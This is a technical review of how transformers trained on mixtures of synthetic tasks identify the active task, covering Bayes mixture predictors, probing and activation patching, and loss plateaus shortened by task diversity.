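# How transformers trained on a mixture of tasks learn to tell which task is active

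## Task mixtures, task selection and the question of a separate mechanism

A transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models, reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. Once trained, it can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*. A language model completes it with *dog*, although nothing in the prompt mentions translation.

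To answer correctly, the model has to determine which task the examples call for, a step called task selection. The part of the computation that then produces the answer is called the solver. It is unclear whether training produces separate mechanisms for the two. The selector could be a distinct component that many solvers share, or the choice of task could result from how the solvers themselves work. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still describes how a transformer picks the right rule from its context as an open question.

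How transformers identify the active task is hard to study in language models, because nobody has a full list of the tasks in their training text. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small transformers trained on synthetic data, where the experimenter defines every task.

### The standard experiment

Much later work follows the training setup of Garg and colleagues. They start with a task family, a set of tasks of the same kind, such as all linear functions of 20 numbers. For each training sequence, a program draws one task from the family (here, one list of 20 weights) and some random inputs. It computes the output for each input and writes the input-output pairs one after another into a prompt. The transformer predicts each output from the current input and the pairs before it. Training lowers the squared error averaged over all these predictions, so the network learns to predict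 from no examples, one example, two and so on.

The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and was trained on 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 steps. On new functions, its error came close to that of least squares, the optimal method for this problem. Memorizing training functions cannot explain this result, because the best match among the 32 million weight vectors in the training data would give an error of about 0.2, while the model's error with 40 examples fell below 0.001.

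When all the training data comes from a single function family, the model does not have to identify the family. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) added a step to the sampling. They first drew a family with set probabilities (the mixing proportions), then a function from that family, then the inputs. Training data generated this way is a task mixture. They drew the inputs in the same way for every family, so only the relation between inputs and outputs could identify the family.

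In some mixtures, a single input narrows down which task is active. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) combines regression tasks, whose inputs are random real numbers, with parity tasks, whose inputs are strings of +1 and −1. A network can tell the two groups apart from one input without having learned much about reading examples.

Some experiments use a plain stream of symbols instead of pairs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, generated sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain is one task, and the network predicts every next symbol.

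### Parts of the network and ways to inspect them

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the sequence, called the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds to. An attention head moves information to one position from others, selected by their location or content. An MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) then transforms the information at each position separately. Because the examples in a prompt are at different positions, attention has to move evidence about the task between positions before an MLP block can use it.

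Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can use these to work out when an ability appeared. Gibson and colleagues, for instance, compared each checkpoint's predictions with those of four idealised strategies and recorded which strategy was closest.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the identity of the active task, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) note in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* that editing an activation until the probe predicts a different task often doesn't change the network's predictions to match.

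Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it into a run on another prompt. Gibson and colleagues took the output of the second attention layer on a sequence from one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from a different chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain. An internal direction that encodes the active task and has this kind of effect is called a task vector.

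### Which family, and which task within it

When a mixture contains several families of tasks, a model has to identify both the family and the task within it, and it can do one without the other. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, give a clear example using the numbers 0 to 15. One family contains the 16 rotations, each of which adds a constant to every number and wraps round at 16. The other contains all one-to-one mappings of the 16 numbers, about 20 trillion of them. Each family supplies half of the sequences.

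A prompt can settle the lower level (the task within a family) before the upper level (the family). Suppose the first pair is 3 and 7. If the family is rotations, the task must be "add 4", but the pair is no evidence about the family, which stays at even odds. A second pair that fits "add 4" raises the probability of rotations to 0.938, because a random mapping would agree only one time in 15. A third raises it to 0.995.

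During training, a model can also learn to tell tasks apart before it learns to identify the function within a task. Kim and colleagues found that during the plateau, the long stretch in which the loss barely falls, their models already answered differently for linear and quadratic regression but did not use the examples to find the particular function.

After both levels of selection, the network still has to solve the task, for example by adding 4 to the query. For some families, this third part is hard to separate from selection. In linear regression, most of the computation goes into finding the 20 weights, and multiplying them by the query is easy. A network could even skip finding the weights. Mittal and colleagues describe an alternative in which attention compares the query with each example and averages the outputs of the similar ones, without ever identifying a task. The idea of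 a separate selector is clearest at the level of families, or where training uses a short, fixed list of tasks.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) makes a related distinction for language models. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from how the inputs and labels look, while in task learning it picks up a new mapping from the input-label pairs. A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough for the model to recognize the task, even if the prompt does not show which label goes with which review. Recognition in this sense is only part of task selection, because two synthetic task families may have the same inputs and differ only in how the outputs depend on them.

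### The ideal predictor for a mixture

Short prompts often fit several families. No algorithm can then name the family with certainty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and the best available policy is to hedge. For examples D and a query x, the hedged prediction of the answer y is

p(y | x, D) = Σₘ p(m | D) · p(y | x, D, m)

The sum runs over the families m. The first factor is the posterior probability of family m given the examples. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the family's mixing proportion times the probability that the family would have produced those examples. This form assumes that the query provides no information about the family. The second factor is the prediction given that family m is active, which is itself a posterior-weighted average over the family's tasks. The full sum is the Bayes mixture predictor, and no other predictor has a lower average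 loss on the training mixture. When the loss is squared error, the ideal output is the average of the families' numerical predictions, weighted by the same posterior probabilities.

In a simple example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Someone picks one of them at random and flips heads, heads, tails. The first coin produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The ratio is four to one, so the posterior probabilities are 0.8 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second. The next flip is therefore heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

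Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on this mixture and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. For the second network, the ideal predicted probability of heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.6. This differs from the ideal answer for the two-coin mixture only because the two networks could learn different things about which coins were possible. On test sequences of 256 flips from the two original coins, the first network's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit gap between the two ideal predictors.

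### What a label changes

Some experimenters put a marker in the prompt that names the active task or family. The network then only has to learn to read the marker to identify that task or family, instead of inferring it.

The coin example shows how much a label can reduce loss. A predictor that knows which coin is in play has an average loss of 0.72 bits per flip. Without the label, the loss on the first flip is one bit, but the gap closes quickly. However long the sequence, the ideal unlabelled predictor's total loss is at most one bit higher than the labelled predictor's, because identifying one of two equally likely coins takes one bit of information. With M equally likely families, the limit is log₂ M bits. A label therefore adds little for a network that already selects well from examples.

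In *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?*, Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of labelling the function family in a mixture of linear, quadratic and cubic functions. A label naming the family brought minimal improvement, and using a fixed random vector as each family's label worsened results on quadratic and cubic functions. The researchers suggest that the network may have treated the labels as noise. Another possibility is that prompts of up to 100 pairs already made the family clear, and that the network still had to infer the particular function even with a label. This one comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

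A task label can still change the course of training. Gibson and colleagues' network normally memorised the chains first only if there were fewer than about 94 of them. With more chains, it directly learned a general method that works on unseen chains. Supplying the identity of the active chain to an MLP block in the second layer raised that threshold about tenfold.

Transformers may also use different mechanisms to identify a task from a label and from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that language models use partly different attention heads when they infer a task from an instruction and when they infer it from demonstrations. Results from mixtures with task labels are therefore weak evidence about how models select a task from examples.

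### Two possible designs

In one design, a separate component identifies the active task, and the solvers use its output. Several task families depend on this component, and a family added to the mixture later can use it too. In the other design, each solver has its own check of how well the examples fit its task, and the network adds the solvers' contributions to produce the final answer.

A network could match the ideal predictor with or without a separate step for recognising the task. In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the prediction depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. A network could convert that difference into a posterior and use it to blend two stored predictions, or it could map the difference directly to the final prediction of 0.68. Both methods give the same output, so Panwar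 and colleagues could argue from the formula that recognition and solution are intertwined, while others interpret similar behaviour as a choice between algorithms.

Mittal and colleagues compared a standard transformer with a model in which one network compressed the examples into a short vector and a second network saw only that vector and the query. The two models were about equally accurate on data like the training data. By editing the short vector, the researchers could make the second model answer as if a different task were active, but when they searched the standard transformer, they found no activation that worked in the same way.

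That negative result does not hold for every standard transformer. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained ordinary transformers on mixtures of three tasks, including a mixture of three biased dice. The internal state was close to a weighted average of three task vectors, with weights near the posterior probabilities of the tasks. When the researchers substituted their own weights, the output moved towards the corresponding blend. The most likely reason for the difference is that a network trained on a few fixed tasks benefits from storing each one separately, whereas most of Mittal and colleagues' tasks varied continuously. Even so, an activation that switches between three dice is not necessarily one that several task families share.

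Recognising which family a task belongs to can take the same computation as solving it. To detect a rotation, a network has to subtract inputs from outputs. When Dalal and colleagues reshuffled the meaning of the symbols for every sequence and gave the key at the start of the prompt, their networks failed to identify rotations, even at 316 million parameters. The networks did identify mappings that undo themselves when applied twice, which can be detected by matching symbols, without arithmetic. A selector for rotations would have to share the solver's arithmetic or contain a copy of it.

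### Three possible timings

Selection could form before the solvers, together with them, or after them. Selection lowers the loss only when there are different answers to choose between, so it can form first only if the network already has crude answers that differ by family. The usual candidate for such an answer is the family's no-context function, which is the best prediction for that family based on the query alone. If the solvers form first, the network must combine them in fixed proportions, regardless of the prompt, until selection forms.

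The table gives what one would expect in each case. The entries under forgetting describe a model after further training on only some of its families. They are the least certain for the timings, because parts that formed at different times may still fail together.

| | Loss curves | Internal measurements | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection before solvers | A plateau at the level of the no-context functions, then a drop as solvers form | Probes read the family before the model can solve its tasks | The model may lose a solver and still tell the families apart |
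| Selection together with solvers | One drop, with no stage in between | Probe accuracy and task accuracy rise over the same steps | Both may fail together |
| Selection after solvers | A plateau at the level of a fixed blend, then a second drop | Inserting the task's identity at an early checkpoint sharply improves the answers | The model may fall back on the fixed blend, with solvers intact |
| Distinct selector | Several families improve at once; a family added later has a short plateau | One patch switches tasks across several families | Loss of access: the solver survives, and brief retraining or a patch restores it |
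| Selection spread through solvers | Families improve on separate schedules | Probes may succeed, but no single patch switches tasks cleanly | Erasure, one family at a time, with slow relearning |

Loss curves are the easiest of these to collect but also the easiest to misread. A network that has learned both coins but cannot select between them predicts heads with probability 0.5 and has a loss of one bit per flip, the same as a network that has learned nothing about either. Task families may also improve together because they share some computation other than selection. Kim and colleagues found signs of such a shared structure across their tasks but could not identify it.

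Knowing exactly when task selection appears in training also wouldn't show whether it is a separate mechanism. If selection and solving appear over the same few thousand steps, they could be a single mechanism, or two separate parts that develop together because neither is much use alone. Gibson and colleagues give a version of this argument for a network that blends two subcircuits. The gradient on the blending weight is proportional to the difference between the subcircuits' predictions, so it is zero while they agree. If selection appears early, as different default answers for different task families, those defaults could come from a shared selector, or each could depend on its own test of the examples.

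The rotation experiment has the same problem. For about 80,000 steps, the network of Dalal and colleagues treated every sequence as an arbitrary one-to-one mapping and only ruled out outputs that had already appeared. Then, in the one run they describe, it abruptly developed a preference for rotations, which they measure by the extra probability it puts on the rotation's answer. That extra probability would be zero if the network recognised rotations but could not yet add, and also if it could add but did not recognise rotations. Distinguishing these cases requires probing or patching the network at checkpoints from the plateau.

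## How closely trained models match the ideal predictor for a mixture

A simple way to study task selection is to compare a fully trained model's outputs with those of the Bayes mixture predictor. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that this predictor has the lowest average training loss whatever the network's architecture. Because this result doesn't depend on the architecture, only experiments can show whether a particular transformer can represent the predictor and whether training will find it.

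### Mixtures of regression tasks

Panwar and colleagues made an early, broad comparison of this kind. Their cleanest test used two families of linear functions of ten numbers. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the other nine weights were random. This mixture is simple enough that they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly.

The transformer's error almost exactly matched the mixture predictor's at every prompt length. Two predictors can have the same average error and still give different answers, so the researchers also worked out which weights the network was implicitly using. They paired the same examples with 20 different queries and solved for the weights that would produce the network's 20 answers. These were almost identical to the mixture predictor's weights.

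With no examples, the first of these implied weights was about 0, the average of 3 and −3, and it moved towards the correct value as the number of examples grew. After training on a two-to-one mixture, it started at 1. The researchers also built prompts in which the first input was always 0, so the examples contained no information about the family. On these prompts, the implied weight stayed near 0 however many examples the network received. A network that guessed one family and solved only for that family would have had an implied weight of 3 or −3 on every prompt.

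Panwar and colleagues also mixed more varied function classes, including neural networks and decision trees. One mixture combined ordinary linear regression with sparse regression, in which only three weights are nonzero. They compared the mixture-trained transformer with standard algorithms and with transformers trained on a single family. On ordinary prompts, it performed about as well as least squares and the ordinary-only transformer. On sparse prompts, it performed about as well as Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights, and the sparse-only transformer. Each single-family transformer did much worse on the other family's prompts. The mixture-trained transformer had clearly learned to adapt to the family, but this test is looser than the first, because matching a single-family transformer doesn't show how the model weighs the families while the examples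 still fit both.

### A mixture of three Markov families

Feder and Urbanke measured the gap to the ideal in bits, on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains with 64 symbols:

- **Product:** each symbol stands for a pair of values, and the two values follow independent chains.
- **Uniform base:** each symbol has its own random set of probabilities for what comes next, with no symbols favoured throughout the chain.
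- **Shared base:** the same symbols tend to be common after every symbol, so transitions from one symbol are informative about transitions from another.

Two-layer and four-layer transformers were each trained twice on 19.2 million unlabelled sequences. After four symbols, the expected loss on the next symbol was 0.0197 and 0.0190 bits above the ideal for the two-layer networks, and 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits above it for the four-layer networks. These gaps are small compared with the 6-bit loss of a uniform guess among 64 symbols.

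However, four symbols provide little information about the family. Feder and Urbanke calculated that knowing the family would reduce the ideal predictor's total loss over the first four predictions by only 0.176 bits. Identifying one of three equally likely families takes 1.585 bits, so the ideal predictor has about a ninth of the information it would need. The test therefore shows that the networks hedge well between families, but it provides little evidence of how well they identify the right one.

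For longer sequences, the researchers estimated the ideal predictor by sampling and used 64 test sequences per family instead of 1,024. After 1,024 symbols, the four-layer networks' loss per prediction was still about 0.036 bits lower than the two-layer networks'. No predictor can beat the ideal one on average, so the two-layer networks' loss must have been at least that much higher than the ideal predictor's.

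In this mixture, a network can predict perfectly without ever identifying the active family. The uniform-base and shared-base families can both produce nearly any table of transition probabilities, though not equally often. Once a sequence is long enough to reveal the table, knowing the family would not improve predictions of the next symbol. Feder and Urbanke proved that for 16/27 of the sequences, even unlimited data leaves some doubt about which of these two families is active.

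### Why models favour the simplest family that fits

Families can also be nested, so that a more complex family can produce everything a simpler one can. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains. The next symbol depends only on the previous symbol in an order-1 chain, and on the previous three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the two older symbols, so a model could treat every sequence as order 3 without ruling out the chain that produced it.

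On new order-1 sequences, the trained network's predictions were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the current one. On order-3 sequences, they were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the last three symbols.

The Bayes mixture predictor has the same preference, even when both orders are equally common in training. Its weight on order s depends on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the sequence X averaged over all chains P of that order:

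p(X | s) = ∫ p(X | P) p(P | s) dP

A sequence of T symbols determines each free parameter of the chain to within roughly 1/√T. Only about that fraction of the parameter's possible range fits the data well, and the rest contributes almost nothing to the average. With d parameters, the fraction that fits is about T^(−d/2). Taking logarithms gives

log p(X | s) ≈ log p(X | best-fitting chain of order s) − (d/2) log T

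The last term is the complexity penalty. An order-s chain on V symbols has d = Vˢ(V − 1) free parameters. Deora and colleagues used three symbols, which gives 6 parameters for order 1 and 54 for order 3. If an order-1 chain produced the sequence, the best chains of the two orders fit it about equally well, and the penalty favours order 1 by 24 log T. If an order-3 chain produced it, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the 24 log T difference in penalty.

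The approximation requires long sequences, but T was only 300 in the experiment, so each of the 27 possible three-symbol histories appeared only about 11 times. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the preference more reliably than its size. In simpler cases, the preference can be calculated exactly. In Dalal and colleagues' rotation experiment, for example, four pairs that fit a rotation are 2,730 times as probable under the rotation family as under the family of all one-to-one mappings.

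Deora and colleagues found the same preference for the simpler family in regression. One family of tasks used all the weights, and the other used only the first half. When there were enough examples to determine half the weights but not all of them, solutions from both families fitted the examples perfectly, but the network's predictions were closer to those of the simpler solution.

This preference seems to come from the training mixture. A transformer that Deora and colleagues trained only on order-3 chains did not switch to order-1 statistics when given an order-1 sequence. Panwar and colleagues found something similar with sums of waves. A network trained on a single family containing ten frequencies favoured none of them, but one trained on a mixture of ten families, each with a different maximum frequency, favoured low frequencies when there were few examples. The ideal predictor also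 favours low frequencies, because they occur in more of those families.

Deora and colleagues compared the network with frequency counts, not with the exact mixture predictor. On long prompts, this comparison mostly shows that the network ends up using the right order. For mixtures of regression families, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) prove in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that the error from not knowing the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Agreement on long prompts is therefore weak evidence about how a model weights the families. Short prompts are a better test because several families are still plausible.

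### Does a model have to recognise the task first?

Researchers disagree about what these matches imply. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) describes the behaviour as algorithm selection, in which the network uses the examples to choose a suitable procedure. Its transformers, trained on mixtures such as regression and classification, came close to the best standard algorithm for each task. Panwar and colleagues argue that no such selection is necessary. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

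1. Training minimises squared error, and the predictor with the lowest average error is the posterior mean.
2. For a mixture, the posterior mean is the sum of the families' own ideal predictions, each multiplied by that family's posterior probability.
3. Trained transformers closely match this sum.
4. The sum uses the examples both to weight the families and to solve the task, without first settling on one family.

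They conclude that a transformer does not need to recognise the task separately, and that recognition and solution are intertwined.

The first two steps are mathematics, and the ±3 experiment strongly supports the third. The argument is weakest in moving from the fourth step to the conclusion. The formula specifies the right output for each prompt, but not how a network should calculate it. Because the formula has a separate factor for the probability of each family, a network could match it exactly by calculating those probabilities in one component, passing them to several solvers and adding up the results.

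As in the coin example, a network could get the same outputs without a separate selector. Suppose that in the ±3 experiment, the examples give a probability of 0.8 to the family with first weight 3, and 0.2 to the family with first weight −3. One network might solve a regression for each family and average the two answers using those probabilities. Another might set the first weight to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 and solve a single regression for the other nine weights. Both networks make the same predictions because, for given examples, each family's answer changes linearly with the first weight. In the second network, the family is one more unknown number in the regression. Panwar and colleagues note that this mixture is equivalent to a single family with a two-peaked distribution of weights.

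This shortcut depends on how similar the two families are. A separate selector would be more useful for a mixture of ordinary and sparse regression, which require quite different calculations. But Panwar and colleagues relied on the looser comparison with specialists for that mixture.

Wakayama and Suzuki show that a general design can also work without a dedicated family variable. They analyse a simplified transformer that turns each example into a list of features, averages the lists, and gives the average and the query to a second network. They prove that, with enough features and training prompts, the gap between this model and the ideal mixture predictor can become arbitrarily small. The average may well contain information about the family, but the design doesn't require it to.

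Some studies report a model's probability for each family. Dalal and colleagues calculate it from the model's output, for example from the extra probability on the rotation's answer. They found an average error below 0.001 when the choice was between mappings that return every item to its starting point after two applications and mappings that do so after three. Neither family contains the other, so a preference for the smaller family cannot explain the result. These estimates don't show whether the model represents the family internally, because any network with the same outputs would get the same score.

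The outputs rule out the possibility that the model commits to a single family before solving the task, since that is incompatible with the implied weight of 0 in the ±3 experiment. They cannot distinguish a selector that passes on graded probabilities from a calculation with no separate selector. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention could add up the evidence for each family and convert the totals into weights, but they note that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." A match in a finished model also doesn't show whether selection formed before, during or after the solvers.

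A model's mistakes may be more informative about its internal design than its matches with the ideal predictor, because different designs can fail in different ways. If a model has a separate selector and only that part is faulty, its output should combine the correct predictions for each family in the wrong proportions. Some models still fall short of the ideal after training. The smallest transformer in one of Deora and colleagues' comparisons learned the order-1 statistics but never the order-3 ones. When their standard network received order-2 chains, which were not in its training mixture, it did not apply the order-1 rule, but its predictions did not clearly follow order-2 or order-3 statistics either.

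Panwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Allan Raventós and colleagues, training transformers on fixed lists of regression tasks and testing them on new tasks. With up to 64 tasks in the training list, the transformers behaved like the ideal predictor for that list. With 4,096 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, the ideal method for tasks drawn from the full range. With 128 to 2,048, they matched neither. The outputs alone do not show whether these transformers blended two stored methods or used a single method in between.

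## Loss curves: plateaus and sudden jumps

The loss curve for in-context learning usually has a long plateau followed by a steep fall. Experiments on task mixtures mostly contradict the idea that this fall marks the moment when the network learns to tell one task family from another.

### Mixtures shorten the plateau

Kim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on combinations of one to six families. Four of the families have random real numbers as inputs:

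- **Linear regression:** the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs.
- **Sparse linear regression:** the same, but only three of the ten weights are nonzero.
- **Quadratic regression:** the output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs.
- **Leaky ReLU regression:** a linear function whose negative values are halved.

The other two families are sparse parities, whose inputs are strings of ten values, each +1 or −1. The output is the product of the values at two hidden positions in one family and at three in the other. Each prompt contained 120 input-output pairs and no task label.

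The researchers divided each family's loss by the loss of its no-context function (the best prediction from the query alone), so that every plateau had a height of about 1. A plateau ended when this scaled loss, averaged over 100 steps, fell below 0.8. A family counted as learned when the test error fell below 0.2 or, for parities, when accuracy passed 95%. The table gives the average time to leave the plateau in thousands of steps, with the time to learn the family in brackets.

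| Family | Alone | With one other family | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 9.0 (12.1) | 6.1 (7.6) | 1.9 (2.4) |
| Sparse linear regression | 16.5 (18.4) | 4.7 (6.6) | 1.9 (2.4) |
| Quadratic regression | 13.1 (14.2) | 7.6 (9.5) | 2.4 (4.8) |
| Leaky ReLU regression | 7.4 (8.9) | 3.7 (5.0) | 1.9 (2.4) |
| Sparse parity, size 2 | over 1,000 | 16.1 (26.5) | 2.3 (3.0) |
| Sparse parity, size 3 | over 1,000 | 19.9 (32.1) | 3.2 (5.0) |

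On average, a network trained on all six families learned every one of them within about 5,000 steps, fewer than a network trained on only the easiest family needed. The difference was most striking for the two sparse parities, which did not leave their loss plateaus in a million steps when each was trained alone but did so within a few thousand steps in the full mixture.

The gain is even larger when measured in linear regression sequences. Each training step used 64 sequences, so each family in the full mixture supplied about 11. A network trained only on linear regression left the plateau after about 576,000 linear sequences, while the network trained on the full mixture left it after about 20,000 linear sequences.

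An earlier version of the same work, *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), let the total grow with the number of families. A run on nine families therefore processed nine times as much data per step as a run on one, which alone could have made learning faster. The version that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 held the total at 64, and the effect remained.

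The effect also remained when the families were not equally common. In one mixture of five families, one supplied half of the sequences and the other four an eighth each. Quadratic regression left its plateau after 2,400 steps, compared with 10,200 when trained alone, and both parity families left theirs within 3,000 steps. The gains for linear and sparse linear regression were small, because in this comparison they needed only 2,800 and 2,300 steps alone. These baselines are far shorter than the 9,000 and 16,500 steps in the main table, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, especially for these two families.

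The plateau shortened in the same way in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that move information between positions without standard attention. It also shortened in a simple language task, where the network had to work out from five examples which of four listed words to repeat. A transformer trained only on this task stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Adding an easier version with two listed words shortened the plateau to 3,200 steps.

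One task family, Regbench, did not benefit from mixing. In Regbench, a network predicts strings generated by random automata, which are simple machines that move between a few states. When Kim and colleagues mixed it with quadratic regression, the plateau became shorter for quadratic regression but not for Regbench. They describe the benefit of mixing as a general tendency, not a law.

### What the network outputs on the plateau

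A network can have learned something even while its loss is flat. On the size-2 parity, accuracy during the plateau was about 0.55, slightly above chance. The extra 0.05 comes from the no-context function, which is the best guess without examples. Most pairs of positions have a product of +1 when nearly all ten inputs have the same sign, and −1 when the signs are split about evenly. The best guess is therefore −1 when four, five or six of the inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise, which is right 55% of the time.

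For linear regression, the no-context function, which does not use the examples in the prompt, depends on how the experimenter draws the weights. If each weight averages μ across tasks, the best guess without those examples is μ times the sum of the inputs.

Kim and colleagues found that in a mixture, the network's output on the plateau was very close to the no-context function of the family that produced the prompt. The network could therefore select the family but not the particular function within it.

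How much this shows depends on which task families are in the mixture. One test combined linear regression with size-2 parity. The type of input identifies the family in that mixture, so a network could learn one default for each type and ignore all the examples, which would not be selection from the prompt in any useful sense.

Their mixture of linear and quadratic regression is a much better test, because the inputs for both families came from the same normal distribution. The average weight was negative for linear regression (μ = −0.5) and positive for quadratic regression (μ = 0.5). If s is the sum of the inputs in the query, the no-context function is −0.5s for linear regression and a positive multiple of s² for quadratic regression. With ten inputs and s = 4, the best guess without context is −2 for linear regression and about 2.5 for quadratic regression.

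A network that ignored the examples would produce the same output for this query in both cases. With ten inputs, an even blend of the two functions would have an average squared distance of 2.5 from each. The measured distance was close to zero for both families, so the network must have used the examples to tell them apart while it was still on the plateau.

This curve is expected if selection between families forms before the solvers. But the experiment was also set up so that early selection would lower the loss. When the weights in both families average zero, both no-context functions are zero for every query. Recognising the family then changes neither the network's output nor its loss during the plateau, so the plateau doesn't show whether the network has learned selection. Kim and colleagues chose nonzero averages for this test to avoid this problem. Their result shows that a transformer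 can learn to recognise families early when doing so lowers the loss, but it doesn't show that this happens in zero-mean mixtures, where early recognition doesn't lower the loss.

Early recognition may also be crude. In the mixture of linear and quadratic regression, quadratic outputs average about 1.6 and linear outputs average 0, assuming ten inputs. Averaging the outputs in the prompt, without relating them to their inputs, would therefore provide a useful clue. This would be enough to choose between two defaults, but a network might need something quite different to choose between two full solvers. The loss curve can't show whether the finished network uses the same recogniser as it did on the plateau.

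### What the families have in common

To explain why extra families make each one easier to learn, Kim and colleagues propose that the families share some structure. They suggest that the plateau lasts as long as it does because this structure is hard to learn, and that training on several families makes it easier to learn. A shared selector is one candidate for this structure.

To test the idea, they trained a network on one family, saved it as it left the plateau, and then trained the saved network on a different family. Its plateau on the new family was much shorter than that of a network starting from random weights, so something it had learned on the first family was useful for the second.

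The network probably did not transfer a mechanism for choosing between families, because a network trained only on linear regression has no other families to choose from. It does have to find the active function within that family, so the shared structure could include a general way of extracting a function from examples. The result also makes a short plateau for a family added later weaker evidence of a distinct selector, because here the short plateau occurred without any training in family selection.

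An induction head is another candidate for the shared structure. This attention circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Earlier research had linked its formation to the end of plateaus in language models. Kim and colleagues designed a retrieval task that an induction head solves exactly. The prompt lists keys and values, then repeats one of the keys, and the network must output the value that followed it. They chose one of four possible values for each key anew in every prompt, so the network could not solve the task by memorising the pairs.

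Networks that had learned retrieval did not leave the plateau significantly sooner when trained on the regression and parity families. Retrieval requires linking each value to the key before it, so the missing structure is probably not just the ability to link an output to its input either. Kim and colleagues suspect that the structure involves part of an algorithm for finding the active function.

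Faster learning in a mixture does not require selection, as an experiment with a much simpler network shows. The network had two layers, 150 inputs and 15 outputs, and received no examples in a prompt. Each target output was a different weighted sum of the same ten hidden features. The researchers drew the 15 sets of weights around 15 different centres to represent a mixture of tasks, and around a single shared centre for comparison. The plateau was significantly shorter with different centres, probably because varied combinations of the features provide more information about what the features are.

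Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, reproduced the shorter plateau in a six-layer transformer and analysed a one-layer model of linear regression that does use examples. The model multiplies each example's input by its output and averages the results to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then applies a matrix learned in training to this estimate and multiplies the result by the query. The matrix is the same for every prompt, so the model cannot use a different procedure for each family.

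Their mixture contained two task families whose weights varied along partly overlapping directions. The shared directions were more prominent in the training data, and the model learned them first. Learning them also increased a scaling factor applied to every direction, which made the remaining directions quick to learn. A model trained on one family covering all the directions had to learn them all at once from small initial values.

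The analysis supports Kim and colleagues' explanation but predicts a fairly small effect. For two families and very small initial weights, the main part of the plateau shortens by at most about 17%. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, adding one other family shortened the plateau by 32% for linear regression and 72% for sparse linear regression. Either larger transformers benefit more from the same process, or something else contributes.

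### Progress that the loss does not show

Parts of the network can improve long before the loss falls. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied this in small transformers trained on one task at a time. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and produces 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17.

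Each output depends on known positions, so the share of attention on those positions can be measured. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and that gradual change was behind the sudden fall in loss. Much of the rise came before the loss fell. Between about steps 50 and 150, attention improved steadily while the loss barely changed.

Three other things happened during the plateau:

- **Partial solutions:** the network soon got the first output right, because it only had to copy a number. In a similar experiment on adding multi-digit numbers, it first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is only ever 0 or 1.
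- **Repeated outputs:** within about 50 steps, around 80% of the outputs were the same as the next one, although the untrained network rarely repeated itself.
- **Similar internal states:** the vectors at different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that they point in exactly the same direction).

These partial solutions resemble the no-context functions in a mixture, since both are simple predictions that lower the loss before the network can do the full task. Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models, also had nearly parallel internal states, so this part of the pattern also occurs outside toy tasks.

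To find out whether slow learning of attention caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten made the network learn faster, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they fixed the attention weights and embeddings at their final values and trained the rest of the network from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the final MLP weights instead made little difference.

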